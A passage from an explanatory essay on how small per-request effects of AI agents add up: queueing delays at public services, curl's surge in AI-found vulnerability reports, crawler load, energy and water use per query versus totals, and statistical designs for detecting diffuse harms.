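as long as a is less than c. The model assumes that the office takes applications in order, that the work each one needs varies at random, and that nobody gives up. The wait depends on the spare capacity, c − a, which can be tiny even in a large office. One more application also holds up the others, on average by a total of

a / (c − a)² days

| Applications per day | Average time to a decision | Average number undecided | Total delay that one more application causes others |
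|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 | 0.2 days |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 | 2 days |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 | 9 days |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 | 38 days |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 | 990 days |

Going from 5 applications a day to 8 adds 0.3 days to the average wait, while going from 9.5 to 9.9, a 4% increase, adds 8 days. That increase also raises the number of people waiting at any time from 19 to 99, so the last 4% of applications account for about 81% of the waiting. But the applications are all alike, as the discharges into the lake were, so no single one can be identified as part of that 4%.

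The table gives long-run averages. At 9.9 applications a day, the backlog would take years to build up to 99, so a short busy spell does less damage than those averages imply. The backlog grows faster when arrivals exceed capacity. If 12 applications arrive every day for 30 working days, 60 are left over, and if arrivals then drop to 9 a day, the office needs another 60 working days to catch up. People who apply during that catch-up period wait longer because of agents whose episodes ended weeks earlier.

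Longer applications increase waiting times, just as more applications do. Suppose an office receives 9 applications a day, and each one starts taking 10% longer to read. The office can then decide only about 9.1 a day instead of 10, and the average wait rises from 1 day to 11.

### Surges in government services

In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) looked for signs of agentic flooding in 12 countries, which they define as AI agents increasing the number or complexity of requests enough to substantially strain a service. Their definition of "agent" includes an ordinary chatbot with web search.

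For each country, a language model searched 13 areas of government, such as courts, taxes and benefits, and named services that might be affected. This produced 2,288 candidates. Further model calls gathered evidence on them, and a human reviewer made the final decisions. A case had to meet three conditions:

- AI could plausibly make this kind of request cheaper to submit.
- An official or other high-quality source showed that demand had changed in a way that fits.
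- The government body or a reputable outside source attributed the change to AI.

Only 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions met all three conditions, and the third excluded the most candidates. Requests became both more numerous and more complex in 42 cases, only more complex in 34, and only more numerous in 8. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Some of the letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

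In 87% of the cases, people used a language model to write the text, then almost always handled the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents navigating government websites on their own, so most of this evidence concerns people using chatbots.

The data can't establish that AI caused the surges. Demand for public services also changes with the economy and policy, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released in 2022. Only 25 cases have figures for the number of requests over time. The search also included only services with a suspected surge, so there is no comparison with similar services that AI users left alone.

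Schmitz and colleagues reply that any other explanation would require many officials and outside observers in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. That is a fair point, but the mistakes needn't be independent, because officials read the same news about AI, and those in understaffed offices may find it convenient to blame a new technology.

The count could also be too low, because a model's style is often recognizable in a complaint but not in a form with short fields. This could be one reason longer requests appear in the data more often than additional ones.

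The strain so far is moderate. Staff are overworked and some agencies want larger budgets, but earlier campaigns of mass comments did more damage, and Schmitz and colleagues don't expect services to collapse. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn of "paralyzing volumes" of input, but they argue from the mechanism and from examples in a position paper, and don't measure the load on any agency. Moderate strain today is only partly reassuring, because many services run close to capacity. The benefits office in the example takes a day to decide a case when it receives 9 a day, but with 10% more applications, each decision would eventually take ten days.

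A harm check on each request would have caught some of these cases. In Brazil, people applied for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, which a forgery check could stop. A length limit would deal with the 4,000-page letters. But in most cases the users were acting in good faith, and a check on one person's honest complaint would find nothing wrong.

When writing takes almost no effort, even a reader with enough time loses a way to judge how much the sender knows or cares. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, describes a hypothetical public consultation in which every comment comes from a real person whose identity the agency has verified. Officials often treat a long, well-argued comment as a sign that its author knows or cares a lot about the subject. If everyone uses a language model,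 officials can no longer rely on that sign, even though no individual comment is fraudulent.

### Accurate bug reports to curl

The best first-hand record of this problem comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the security reports the project receives from outsiders who think they have found a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit.

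In September 2025, the curl project received three or four security reports per week (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). A team of seven experienced people who maintain its code handled them, and assessing each report took between a few hours and several days.

Many AI-written reports at the time described functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. Checking each report would have worked well against these, since anyone who ran the supposed attack would have seen it fail. At the start of February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

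The nonsense then nearly disappeared, but the number of reports went up. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Around 15% to 16% were real vulnerabilities, at least as large a share as before AI. Maintainers of 27 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. On one day in May, curl received 18 reports, as many as it used to get in two months (Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email, May 18, 2026). In October it received about ten a day for several days (*Daniel's week*, October 24, 2026).

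If a report takes eight hours of work in total, each of the seven maintainers would spend four hours a week on reports at 3.5 reports a week, and 80 hours a week at ten a day. The October rate didn't last. *Daniel's week* of November 21, 2026, records that curl was down to eight new reports in a week, none of which turned out to be a vulnerability. But a backlog from a bad week remains after the rate has fallen. In *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), Stenberg described working through reports almost all day and worrying about the health of the team.

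Better reports can add to maintainers' work. Stenberg notes in slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that maintainers can dismiss an absurd report quickly but need longer to assess one that is detailed and mostly correct. The slides also quote an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000 in labor, about 400 times the cost of the scan, and that doesn't include fixing any of the problems.

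One batch of reports gives an idea of what a check on each report would catch. In late October curl enrolled in a free service from Anthropic that scans open-source software (software whose code anyone may read and reuse). On November 5 the service sent 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
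|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

An accuracy check would have stopped the last four findings and passed the other 41. A stricter check could have saved some time by relabeling the 36 ordinary bugs, but the maintainers would still have had 41 problems to deal with. Thirteen days after the email, 11 were still waiting for a fix. Another batch of 25 arrived in early December, and curl's maintainers put it off until after the next release, according to *Daniel's week* of December 5, 2026.

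Checking reports one at a time can't prevent duplicates either. When several people run the same tools on the same code, they may all find the same flaw and each send a correct report. Only someone who compares the reports can see that all but the first were unnecessary.

Curl's maintainers can't simply ignore the flood of reports. Stenberg (2026) argues in *ignore the slop* that a real vulnerability endangers users no matter who or what found it. Stenberg also explains, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), that if curl refuses to list a real vulnerability in the public catalog of software flaws, the reporter can appeal and someone else will list it. That post announced that curl would handle less serious reports in public, partly to share the work among more people.

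These reports also make curl safer, because they lead to fixes for existing flaws that attackers can find with the same tools. But the benefit per report may be shrinking. Many recent findings involve combinations of settings that no real user is likely to try, and the last vulnerability that the curl project rated as high severity dates from October 2023.

AI also increases the number of people who can help. By late November, curl had accepted code from more than 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year, and Stenberg thinks AI gives many of the newcomers the help and confidence they need. Their contributions also need review and vary in quality, and Stenberg suspects some contributors don't understand the changes their agents wrote. In the queueing formula, AI raises both a and c. Stenberg's accounts suggest that a has grown faster, but they don't show whether that will continue.

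### Crawlers on public websites

Machines also have queues. Crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, caused the outages at small code-hosting sites that Willis and colleagues cite.

The number of requests can understate the load on a server. Websites usually keep ready-made copies of popular pages, which take little work to send, and assemble other pages only when someone asks for them. Suppose people view a million pages a day on a public archive, and the server has to assemble 50,000 of them. A crawler that reads every page once in a day adds 100,000 requests, including 90,000 for rarely visited pages that the server has to assemble. Traffic rises by 10% that day, but the server has to assemble nearly three times as many pages, 140,000 instead of 50,000.

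A harm check on one of these requests would find a program reading a public page, which is what the page is for.

### People claiming what they are owed

A rise in applications may mean that a service has begun to reach the people it was meant for. Confusing rules, long forms and repeated, sometimes humiliating dealings with officials keep some people from claiming money or help they are entitled to. Schmitz and colleagues note that some governments tolerate these burdens, or even maintain them deliberately, because they hold down demand. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past claim numbers, so a chatbot that helped everyone eligible to apply would cause a shortfall even if every claim were valid.

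Effort was also a poor filter. It discourages people with weak claims, but also people who are poor or unused to computers, whose claims may be among the strongest. Removing the effort doesn't guarantee better claims, though. Claimants in the German social courts now contest refusals more often because it is easy, and Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that they have become more likely to win.

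Whether an extra request does more harm than good therefore depends on its value and on the state of the queue. Suppose a valid claim at the benefits office is worth $3,000 to the claimant, and each day of delay costs another applicant $20. When 9 applications arrive per day, one more claim delays the others by 9 days in total, which costs them $180, so the claim is well worth making. At 9.9 a day, the same claim costs them $19,800. Refusing it would be a poor remedy, since the claimant is owed the money. If the office instead hired enough staff to decide 11 applications a day, the average wait would eventually fall from 10 days to less than one, and an extra claim would cost the other applicants about $164.

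## Why do energy and water figures per AI query say little about the total?

A chatbot that writes a benefits claim takes up an official's time and also uses electricity and water in a data center, though the amounts for one short text are tiny. In August 2025 Google published figures for the median text prompt in its Gemini app: 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, 0.26 milliliters of water, and greenhouse gases equivalent to 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide. *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025) compares the electricity to less than nine seconds of television. *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (Axios, 2026) reports that over the same year Google's electricity demand rose 37% and its water consumption rose 34%, to 10.9 billion gallons. Both sets of figures can be right, because the first is for a single prompt and the second is for the whole company.

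### What the published figures include

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google metered the machines that run Gemini and divided their energy use by the number of prompts. Of the 0.24 Wh per prompt, the AI chips used 0.14, and the processors and memory around them used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for busy periods used 0.02, and cooling and other building overhead used another 0.02. A narrower count, covering only active chips in the most efficient data centers, gave 0.10 Wh. Neither count includes energy for model training, data storage, outside networks or the user's own device.

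Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) reached a similar number by simulation in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*. They simulated large open models running on fully loaded servers, drawing 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power draw and building overhead. The median query used 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

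*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites a higher figure from the research group Epoch AI, about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot. This figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

| Figure | What it describes | Idle machines | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 0.24 Wh | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | Included | Left out |
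| Microsoft researchers, 0.31 Wh | Median simulated query to a large open model | Left out | Left out |
| OpenAI, 0.34 Wh | "Average" ChatGPT query, June 2025 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Epoch AI, 0.6 Wh | 100-word message to a free chatbot, July 2026 | Not stated | A share included |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the third figure in a blog post without explaining the method.

Other published numbers vary much more. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collects 134 estimates of the energy AI systems use per task. The 33 for a short chat answer range from 0.032 to 3.3 Wh, a hundredfold difference, mostly because they cover models of different sizes and use different methods. The five for the default model of ChatGPT, Gemini or a comparable large service lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. No one has independently checked Google's data, but the agreement among these five suggests that a few tenths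 of a watt-hour is about right for a short answer.

### The median and the mean

Elsworth and colleagues chose a median because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate share of the energy and would pull up the mean. They ranked Gemini's models by average energy per prompt and reported the average for the model that served the middle prompt. This is a reasonable way to describe typical use, but multiplying the median by the number of prompts doesn't give the total, because it treats the heaviest prompts as typical.

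At Oviedo and colleagues' median of 0.31 Wh per query, a billion queries would take 0.31 gigawatt-hours (GWh), but they estimate that serving a billion queries a day takes 0.73 GWh. Part of the difference is a factor of 1.31 for uneven demand during the day, spare machines and networking. The rest is because the mean query uses about 1.8 times as much energy as the median one.

They then assumed that one query in ten needs long reasoning, with a median answer of 5,000 tokens instead of 300. The total rose to 1.7 GWh, and that tenth of the queries accounted for about 60% of it.

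A median can also stay the same while the total rises steeply. Suppose a service answers 1,000 prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each, and then five of those prompts become agent tasks that use 150 Wh each. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the daily total rises from 240 Wh to 989 Wh.

### Water and carbon

Google's water figure covers cooling at its data centers. Elsworth and colleagues multiplied the electricity the machines used by 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour, the average for the data centers that run Google's language models. The figure leaves out the water that many power plants evaporate to generate electricity.

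The French company Mistral AI reported 45 milliliters of water for a 400-token answer, about 170 times Google's figure for Gemini. Mistral's figure came from a life-cycle analysis, which also counts water used in a product's supply chain. The two companies measured different systems and included different sources of water use, so the comparison doesn't show that Mistral's model needs 170 times as much water as Gemini.

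The carbon figure depends on whether the accounting method counts a company's purchases of clean energy. Google used market-based accounting, which lowers a company's emissions when it buys clean power, even if the grid that supplies a particular data center burns a lot of gas. For 2024, this gave 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. Location-based accounting, which uses the emissions of the local grids and ignores such purchases, gave 345 grams. At that rate, a median prompt would emit about 0.09 grams instead of 0.03. Both per-prompt figures include 0.01 grams for making the hardware.

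The market-based figure has some meaning, because purchases that lead to new wind or solar farms reduce emissions. The location-based figure is a better guide to what the grid around a data center has to generate.

### One request, many calls

The published chat figures cover one question and one answer. An agent turns a user's request into a series of calls to the model, and each call includes the instructions, files and results that have accumulated so far. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites production data showing that the median request from GitHub Copilot's coding agent contains 68,000 tokens of context, compared with roughly 1,000 in ordinary chat. Servers reuse the results of earlier processing, so only about 5,000 of those tokens need computing from scratch in a typical request.

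Two users have estimated the energy from their own logs. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) estimates that a median session with Anthropic's Claude Code used 41 Wh and a working day about 1,300 Wh. That session had five messages from the user and 19 calls that returned the results of the agent's actions to the model. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, analyzed eight weeks of his logs for Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. His 1,138 prompts triggered more than 14,000 model calls and used about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt, which is roughly 600 times Google's figure for a median chat prompt.

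These estimates are rough because Anthropic has published no energy figures per prompt or per token, so Hausfather and Couch both combined exact token counts with guesses about the energy each token takes. About 96% of Hausfather's tokens were stored context that the model reread. The result ranges from 60 to 290 Wh, depending on whether rereading a token takes 1% or 25% of the energy of processing a new one. Hausfather's median session took about 600 Wh, some 15 times Couch's, because it involved far more calls.

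*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured about 830 Wh for an agent solving one task from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. The agent had the machine to itself, whereas a commercial server handles many users' requests together. It used about 63 times as much energy per output token as a busy server running ordinary requests, so the same task would probably use less than 830 Wh on a shared server.

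Better data may be slow to come. The review *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) describes agents' energy use as largely unexplored, and Bahi found no published measurements from any provider of leading agent systems. Google's sustainability page still relies on the prompt data from May 2025.

Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, therefore expects energy per completed task to replace energy per query as the useful measure. But this measure can make a system look efficient even when many of its results are wrong. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) describes a small Mistral model that completed every task in a test but got only 76% of them right, so it used about a third more energy per correct result than per completed task. Energy per correct result would be more informative about an agent's efficiency, but finding the total would still require multiplying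 it by the number of correct results.

### Rebuilding the total

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI multiplied the chips' rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and other equipment. The estimate assumes everything is running at full power, so actual consumption is lower.

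Estimates of consumption support the same conclusion. The consulting firm Gartner, which Bahi cites, expects data centers of all kinds to use 565 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2026, with AI servers using 31% of that, or about 20 GW on average. Ostrovsky estimates that AI uses tens of gigawatts worldwide as of mid-2026 and a few percent of American electricity. Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) gives a figure of about 1% of American electricity, based on the industry's finances, but it covers only generative AI in 2025.

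Chat queries account for very little of this. In July 2025 ChatGPT handled about 2.5 billion queries a day. At 0.34 Wh each, they would use

2.5 billion × 0.34 Wh = 0.85 GWh a day

or about 310 GWh a year. Dividing 0.85 GWh by 24 hours gives an average of 0.035 GW. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's own computing capacity, which grew from 0.6 GW in 2024 to about 1.9 GW in 2025, according to OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*. The table applies the other published estimates to the same 2.5 billion queries.

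| Assumption about each query | Average power |
|---|---|
| 0.34 Wh (OpenAI) | 0.035 GW |
| 0.6 Wh, with a share of development (Epoch AI) | 0.063 GW |
| Mean query, with spare machines and uneven demand (Oviedo and colleagues) | 0.076 GW |
| The same, with one query in ten needing long reasoning | 0.18 GW |
| OpenAI's total computing capacity in 2025 | 1.9 GW |

Even the most generous assumption leaves more than nine-tenths of the capacity unexplained. Part of the gap comes from mismatched dates. If OpenAI's figures are for the end of each year and growth was steady, its capacity in July 2025 was about 1.1 GW, and the last estimate would account for a sixth of that. Another part of the gap comes from comparing average use with capacity, because no company keeps all its chips fully busy.

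Much of the rest is probably development. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as on training the final version of a model. Epoch AI's 0.6 Wh includes only the share of development assigned to one short message, so most development energy is presumably assigned to other uses.

The remaining capacity serves other products. By Bahi's reference values, a short video clip takes about 124 Wh, although estimates range from 4.3 to 944 Wh. A full day of one developer using coding agents takes about 2,150 Wh. Ten million such developers would draw an average of 0.9 GW, 25 times as much as the 2.5 billion chat queries. This total is only illustrative, because the 2,150 Wh figure comes from the logs of Couch and Hausfather, who are both heavy users.

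Even a figure based on agents falls well short of a company's total. As a check, Couch scaled up from personal spending to Anthropic's revenue of about $10 billion a year and got 0.085 GW for serving customers. Anthropic's data center capacity was over 1 GW at the time.

The number of chat users has grown since, but not enough to change the conclusion. ChatGPT had roughly 1 billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. If each sent ten messages a day, at 0.34 Wh per message, the average power draw would be 0.14 GW.

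A billion median Gemini prompts a day would use 88 GWh of electricity and 25 million gallons of water a year. Google used 43.6 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to New Project Media's *Google's global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year*. The prompts would make up about 0.2% of both its electricity and its water use. Gemini would have to answer about 435 billion prompts a day, more than 50 for every person on Earth, to account for all of Google's water use. Google's totals also cover web search, YouTube, cloud customers and offices, and the company doesn't publish AI's share of them.

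Bahi offers a simple rule for going from personal use to the grid. If a billion people each use E watt-hours a day, the average draw in gigawatts is

E / 24

If a billion people each got five short chat answers a day, the answers would draw an average of 0.07 GW. If each person instead got twenty short answers and delegated ten agent tasks a day, the total would be 63 GW, nearly as much as Gartner expects all the world's data centers to draw in 2026. Far fewer than a billion people now delegate ten tasks a day, but the total depends much more on how many eventually do than on whether a chat answer uses 0.24 or 0.34 Wh.

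### Cheaper queries, higher totals

The energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, mostly through better models and software. Brandt (2026) acknowledges in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that Google's electricity demand still grew faster in 2025 than ever before. Total energy use is the number of tasks multiplied by the average energy per task, so it rises whenever the number of tasks grows faster than the energy per task falls.

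The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports the same pattern across the industry. The energy used for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, while the electricity use of AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. If everything those data centers did had become ten times as efficient, they would have done about 15 times as much work as the year before. The number of active users only tripled, so by this rough estimate most of the increase came from more and heavier use per person. The factor of 15 is uncertain because the efficiency figure may not apply to training.

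Efficiency gains may cause some of this growth, because when a task gets cheaper, people do it more often and find new uses for it. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox if the extra use outweighs the saving. *Energy per Successful Goal* cites Uber, which paid half as much for each token as a year earlier but used 5.5 times as many. Its spending on tokens would have risen to 2.75 times the earlier level, and it used up its annual AI budget within months.

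Uber's experience fits a rebound but doesn't prove one, because coding agents also became much more useful during that time. The company might have bought far more tokens even at the old price. Google's total is even weaker evidence, since it includes much besides Gemini. To separate rebound from other growth, researchers would need to know how much people would have used AI if it hadn't become cheaper.

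The same uncertainty affects estimates of savings. Hausfather calculates that eight weeks of coding with agents, which used 170 kilowatt-hours, would have used 950 on hardware from 2020. But the extra energy would have made the agents cost more to run, and some of those tasks might not have seemed worth doing.

Efficiency has kept up with demand before. Oviedo and colleagues cite a 1999 forecast that the internet could use half of the American grid's power by 2010, but data centers peaked at around 2%. They estimate that modest, near-term improvements would cut the energy used by their billion queries with long reasoning from 1.7 GWh to 0.8 GWh. That estimate holds the number and mix of queries fixed, and they warn that lower costs can lead to more and longer queries.

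Demand for computing has so far grown faster than the energy efficiency of AI hardware, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* says improves by about 40% a year. The power that AI data centers require has roughly doubled every year, according to Ostrovsky. The IEA expects a slower rise in electricity use for data centers of all kinds, from 485 TWh in 2025 to about 950 TWh in 2030, partly because shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections hold back construction.

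### The same kilowatt-hour in different places

Even a total in gigawatts doesn't measure harm, which depends on where the electricity and water come from and what else uses the same supply.

Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to power its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Ostrovsky reports that a 2025 analysis by University of Tennessee researchers for *TIME* found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate lung disease, then spiked in nearby neighborhoods. A data center that buys the same amount of electricity from a distant wind farm does not pollute its neighbors' air in this way. Because xAI used Colossus 1 to train its Grok 4 model, an energy figure per query that left out training would have missed these emissions even if it covered air pollution.

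The effect on electricity prices is less clear. Wholesale prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of that rise, or 19 percentage points, to the construction of data centers. Some industry observers instead blame poor demand forecasts by the region's grid operator. They point out that prices rose much less in Texas, which also has many new data centers but relies less on forecasts to set prices.

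A study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity demand grew more tended to have lower average retail prices. Prices in Virginia, Oregon and Iowa, which have some of the highest concentrations of data centers, often rose less than the national average between 2020 and 2025. This doesn't show that data centers keep prices down, because companies may choose to build where power is cheap and plentiful.

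Both results could be right. The IEA explains that a new customer on a grid with spare capacity helps to pay for power plants and lines that already exist, which can lower everyone's price. On a grid with little to spare, the same customer makes new plants and lines necessary. As at the benefits office, the cost of one more unit of demand depends on how close the system already is to its limit. (Who ends up paying for the new plants is up to regulators.)

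The water figure of 0.26 milliliters per prompt is likewise an average for the whole company. That water may make no difference to anyone if it comes from a large river, but it adds to a lasting shortage if it comes from an underground reservoir that refills slowly. Google's policy is to cool new data centers with air where water is scarce. This shifts part of the burden to electricity use, because air cooling generally uses more electricity than water cooling, as Google explains.

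PPC Land reports that Google also designed its new data center in Horndal, Sweden, for air cooling after residents worried about a nearby lake. Residents could raise that concern because they knew which lake might be affected, which they couldn't have learned from an average per prompt.

Google offsets some of its water consumption by paying for projects that restore water supplies. In 2025 these projects returned about 7.7 billion gallons, or 78% of the fresh water Google consumed. This companywide percentage doesn't show whether the water went back to the places that lost it, and water restored in one state doesn't relieve a shortage in another.

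### Users and planners

The figures per query are the right ones for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question, and they are reassuring. An average American household uses about 29,000 Wh a day, and Ostrovsky calculates that it would have to send more than 400 chatbot messages a day to add 1%. Masley, in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*, argues that people worried about the climate should therefore concentrate on power plants, driving and meat. Masley also accepts that AI more broadly is bad for local environments.

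Heavy users of agents can't rely on the chat figures, though their energy use is still modest. Hausfather's use would come to about 1.1 megawatt-hours over a year, a tenth of the electricity an average American household uses, and would produce about 2% of an average American's greenhouse gas emissions. Couch compares a day of coding with agents to running the dishwasher one extra time. Neither thinks individuals cutting back would do much for the climate, and both would rather see cleaner electricity.

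Someone planning a power grid can't conclude from 0.24 Wh per prompt that the load will be small. Data centers accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity consumption in 2025, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. Even if they use only a few percent of all electricity, they can be a large part of what a planner has to add. Individual sites can also be very large. The first phase of a Meta data center due to open by early 2028 will need 1.7 GW, about as much as Seattle at its peak.

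A planner needs to know which site will draw that power and at what hours, because a grid must have enough capacity for peak demand. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that if American data centers cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, by partly shutting down when demand peaks, the grid would have 76 GW of capacity to spare. That 0.25% equals about 22 hours of consumption at average load. A query sent when demand peaks could help make a new power plant necessary, unlike an identical query that uses the same fraction of a watt-hour in the middle of a mild night.

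## How can harm too small to see in one episode be detected?

A grid operator can read the total load from a meter. Many other things that agents affect have no meter, or have one whose reading also changes for unrelated reasons. Researchers then have to infer the harm by comparing many episodes.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new version of an agent leaves more temporary files on a shared disk than the old one. Tasks differ a lot, so the amount left per episode has a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of 100 megabytes. The new version leaves an average of 1 megabyte more per episode, which is only 0.01 standard deviations but adds up to a terabyte over a million episodes.

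The developer assigns each task at random to one of the versions. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) gives a common rule of thumb for the number of episodes each version needs:

n = 16 / d²

where d is the difference between the averages, in standard deviations. The 16 comes from two conventional choices. If the versions are really the same, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time, which sets a threshold of 1.96 standard errors. If they really differ by d, the test should detect it 80% of the time, which takes another 0.84. Both averages are uncertain, so the square of the sum counts twice: 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² is 15.7, which the rule rounds up.

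| Difference in standard deviations | Episodes needed for each version |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 |
| 0.01 | 160,000 |
| 0.001 | 16 million |

A reviewer who reads single transcripts can't detect a difference of 0.01. If the amounts of mess roughly follow a bell curve and the reviewer compares one episode from each version, the new version's episode is messier 50.3% of the time.

A popular service with two million tasks a day could run the larger comparison, collecting the 320,000 episodes for both versions in under four hours. But the developer would need to have thought of measuring temporary files. Measuring everything produces false alarms, since about ten of every 200 measures with no real difference will appear to differ at the 5% level.

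### When both groups share the damage

A randomized trial can miss a severe harm however many episodes it includes. Suppose the benefits office can decide 10 applications a day and receives 9, and a company gives half the applicants an agent that leads them to file 10% more. The office now receives 9.45 a day, and the average wait eventually rises from 1 day to 1.8. Applicants with and without the agent wait in the same queue, so the measured difference between them is zero. The company concludes that the agent doesn't affect waiting times and gives it to everyone. The average wait then rises to 10 days.

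Statisticians call this interference: the outcome for one person depends on what the experimenter gives to others. Ordinary trials assume that it doesn't happen.

Interference can also exaggerate an effect. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, studied booking fees on Airbnb, where a guest put off by the fee at one listing may book another nearby. If the second listing is untreated, it gains the booking that the treated one loses, so comparing the two overstates the loss. To measure this bias, they grouped listings that people tended to view in the same search. They randomized fees listing by listing in a quarter of the groups, and gave every listing in a group the same treatment in the rest. They estimated that interference accounted for 32.6% of the apparent loss of bookings in the listing-by-listing trial.

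Randomizing whole groups or regions keeps most of the interference inside one arm of the trial but makes the estimates less precise. In the simulations in *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference in Online Marketplace Experiments* (2020), this removed up to 62% of the bias but greatly increased the variance. People in one region share the same weather, employers and officials, so each further episode from that region adds less information. If the correlation between episodes in a region is 0.05, detecting a shift of 0.01 standard deviations takes at least 8,000 regions per arm, no matter how many episodes each region provides.

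Harm that builds up is often much larger at the level of a region than in a single episode. When every applicant at an office has the agent, the wait is 10 days instead of 1, and data from a handful of offices might be enough to show the difference.

Researchers can learn more by also varying the share of people treated. In a randomized saturation design, as Liu and Shaikh (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, describe it, they first assign each region a share at random and then choose people within the region to match it. With many offices like the one above, each serving its own region, the long-run results would be:

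| Applicants with the agent | Applications per day | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 1 day |
| 25% | 9.225 | 1.3 days |
| 50% | 9.45 | 1.8 days |
| 75% | 9.675 | 3.1 days |
| 100% | 9.9 | 10 days |

If a trial compared only offices at 0% and 50% adoption, extending a straight line through the results would give a predicted wait of 2.6 days at full adoption.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) used this design to test job placement assistance for young, educated job seekers in France. Each of 235 local labor markets was assigned a share of job seekers to be offered help, either 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. After eight months, those who got help were significantly more likely to have found a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and they came partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help, especially where jobs were scarce.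 The program therefore had very little net benefit, which a simple comparison of people with and without help would have missed.

### Switching a whole system on and off

Some shared resources can't be divided into regions, such as curl's single worldwide queue of security reports. For these, researchers can use a switchback experiment, in which they repeatedly turn a change on and off for the entire system and compare the periods when it was on with those when it was off. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) traces the method to early studies that alternated dairy cows' diets and measured their milk.

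The main difficulty is carryover, where the effects of one period last into the next. If an agent discharges one unit of waste every second day into a pond that clears a tenth of its waste each day, the level eventually alternates between about 5.3 and 4.7 units. Comparing days with and without a discharge therefore suggests that the agent adds about half a unit. If it discharged a unit every day, it would eventually add 10.

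Hu and Wager recommend a burn-in, discarding the data from just after each switch. If the researchers switched the agent every 60 days and ignored the first 30 days each time, they would measure an effect of about 9.8 units, but a single comparison would take four months. Hu and Wager show that without a burn-in, halving the error of a standard switchback can take eight times as many periods. It would take four times as many if there were no carryover.

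Their results assume that the effects of past actions fade exponentially, so they don't cover effects that accumulate or persist. In an irrigation tank that doesn't refill, no burn-in is long enough, because water pumped in one period is still missing in all later ones. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) also warns against switchbacks when carryover is large or when users or regions interact in complex ways. The method is therefore better suited to congestion that clears quickly than to stocks that suffer lasting damage as use accumulates.

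An experiment on such a stock would also cause some of the damage it was meant to measure. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) propose starting with simulated populations of agents. Researchers would vary the rules of interaction until a suspected harm appeared, test ways to prevent it, and then compare the results with data from real deployments. They acknowledge that a simulation can reproduce a pattern without reproducing its actual cause.

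### Better stories that are more alike

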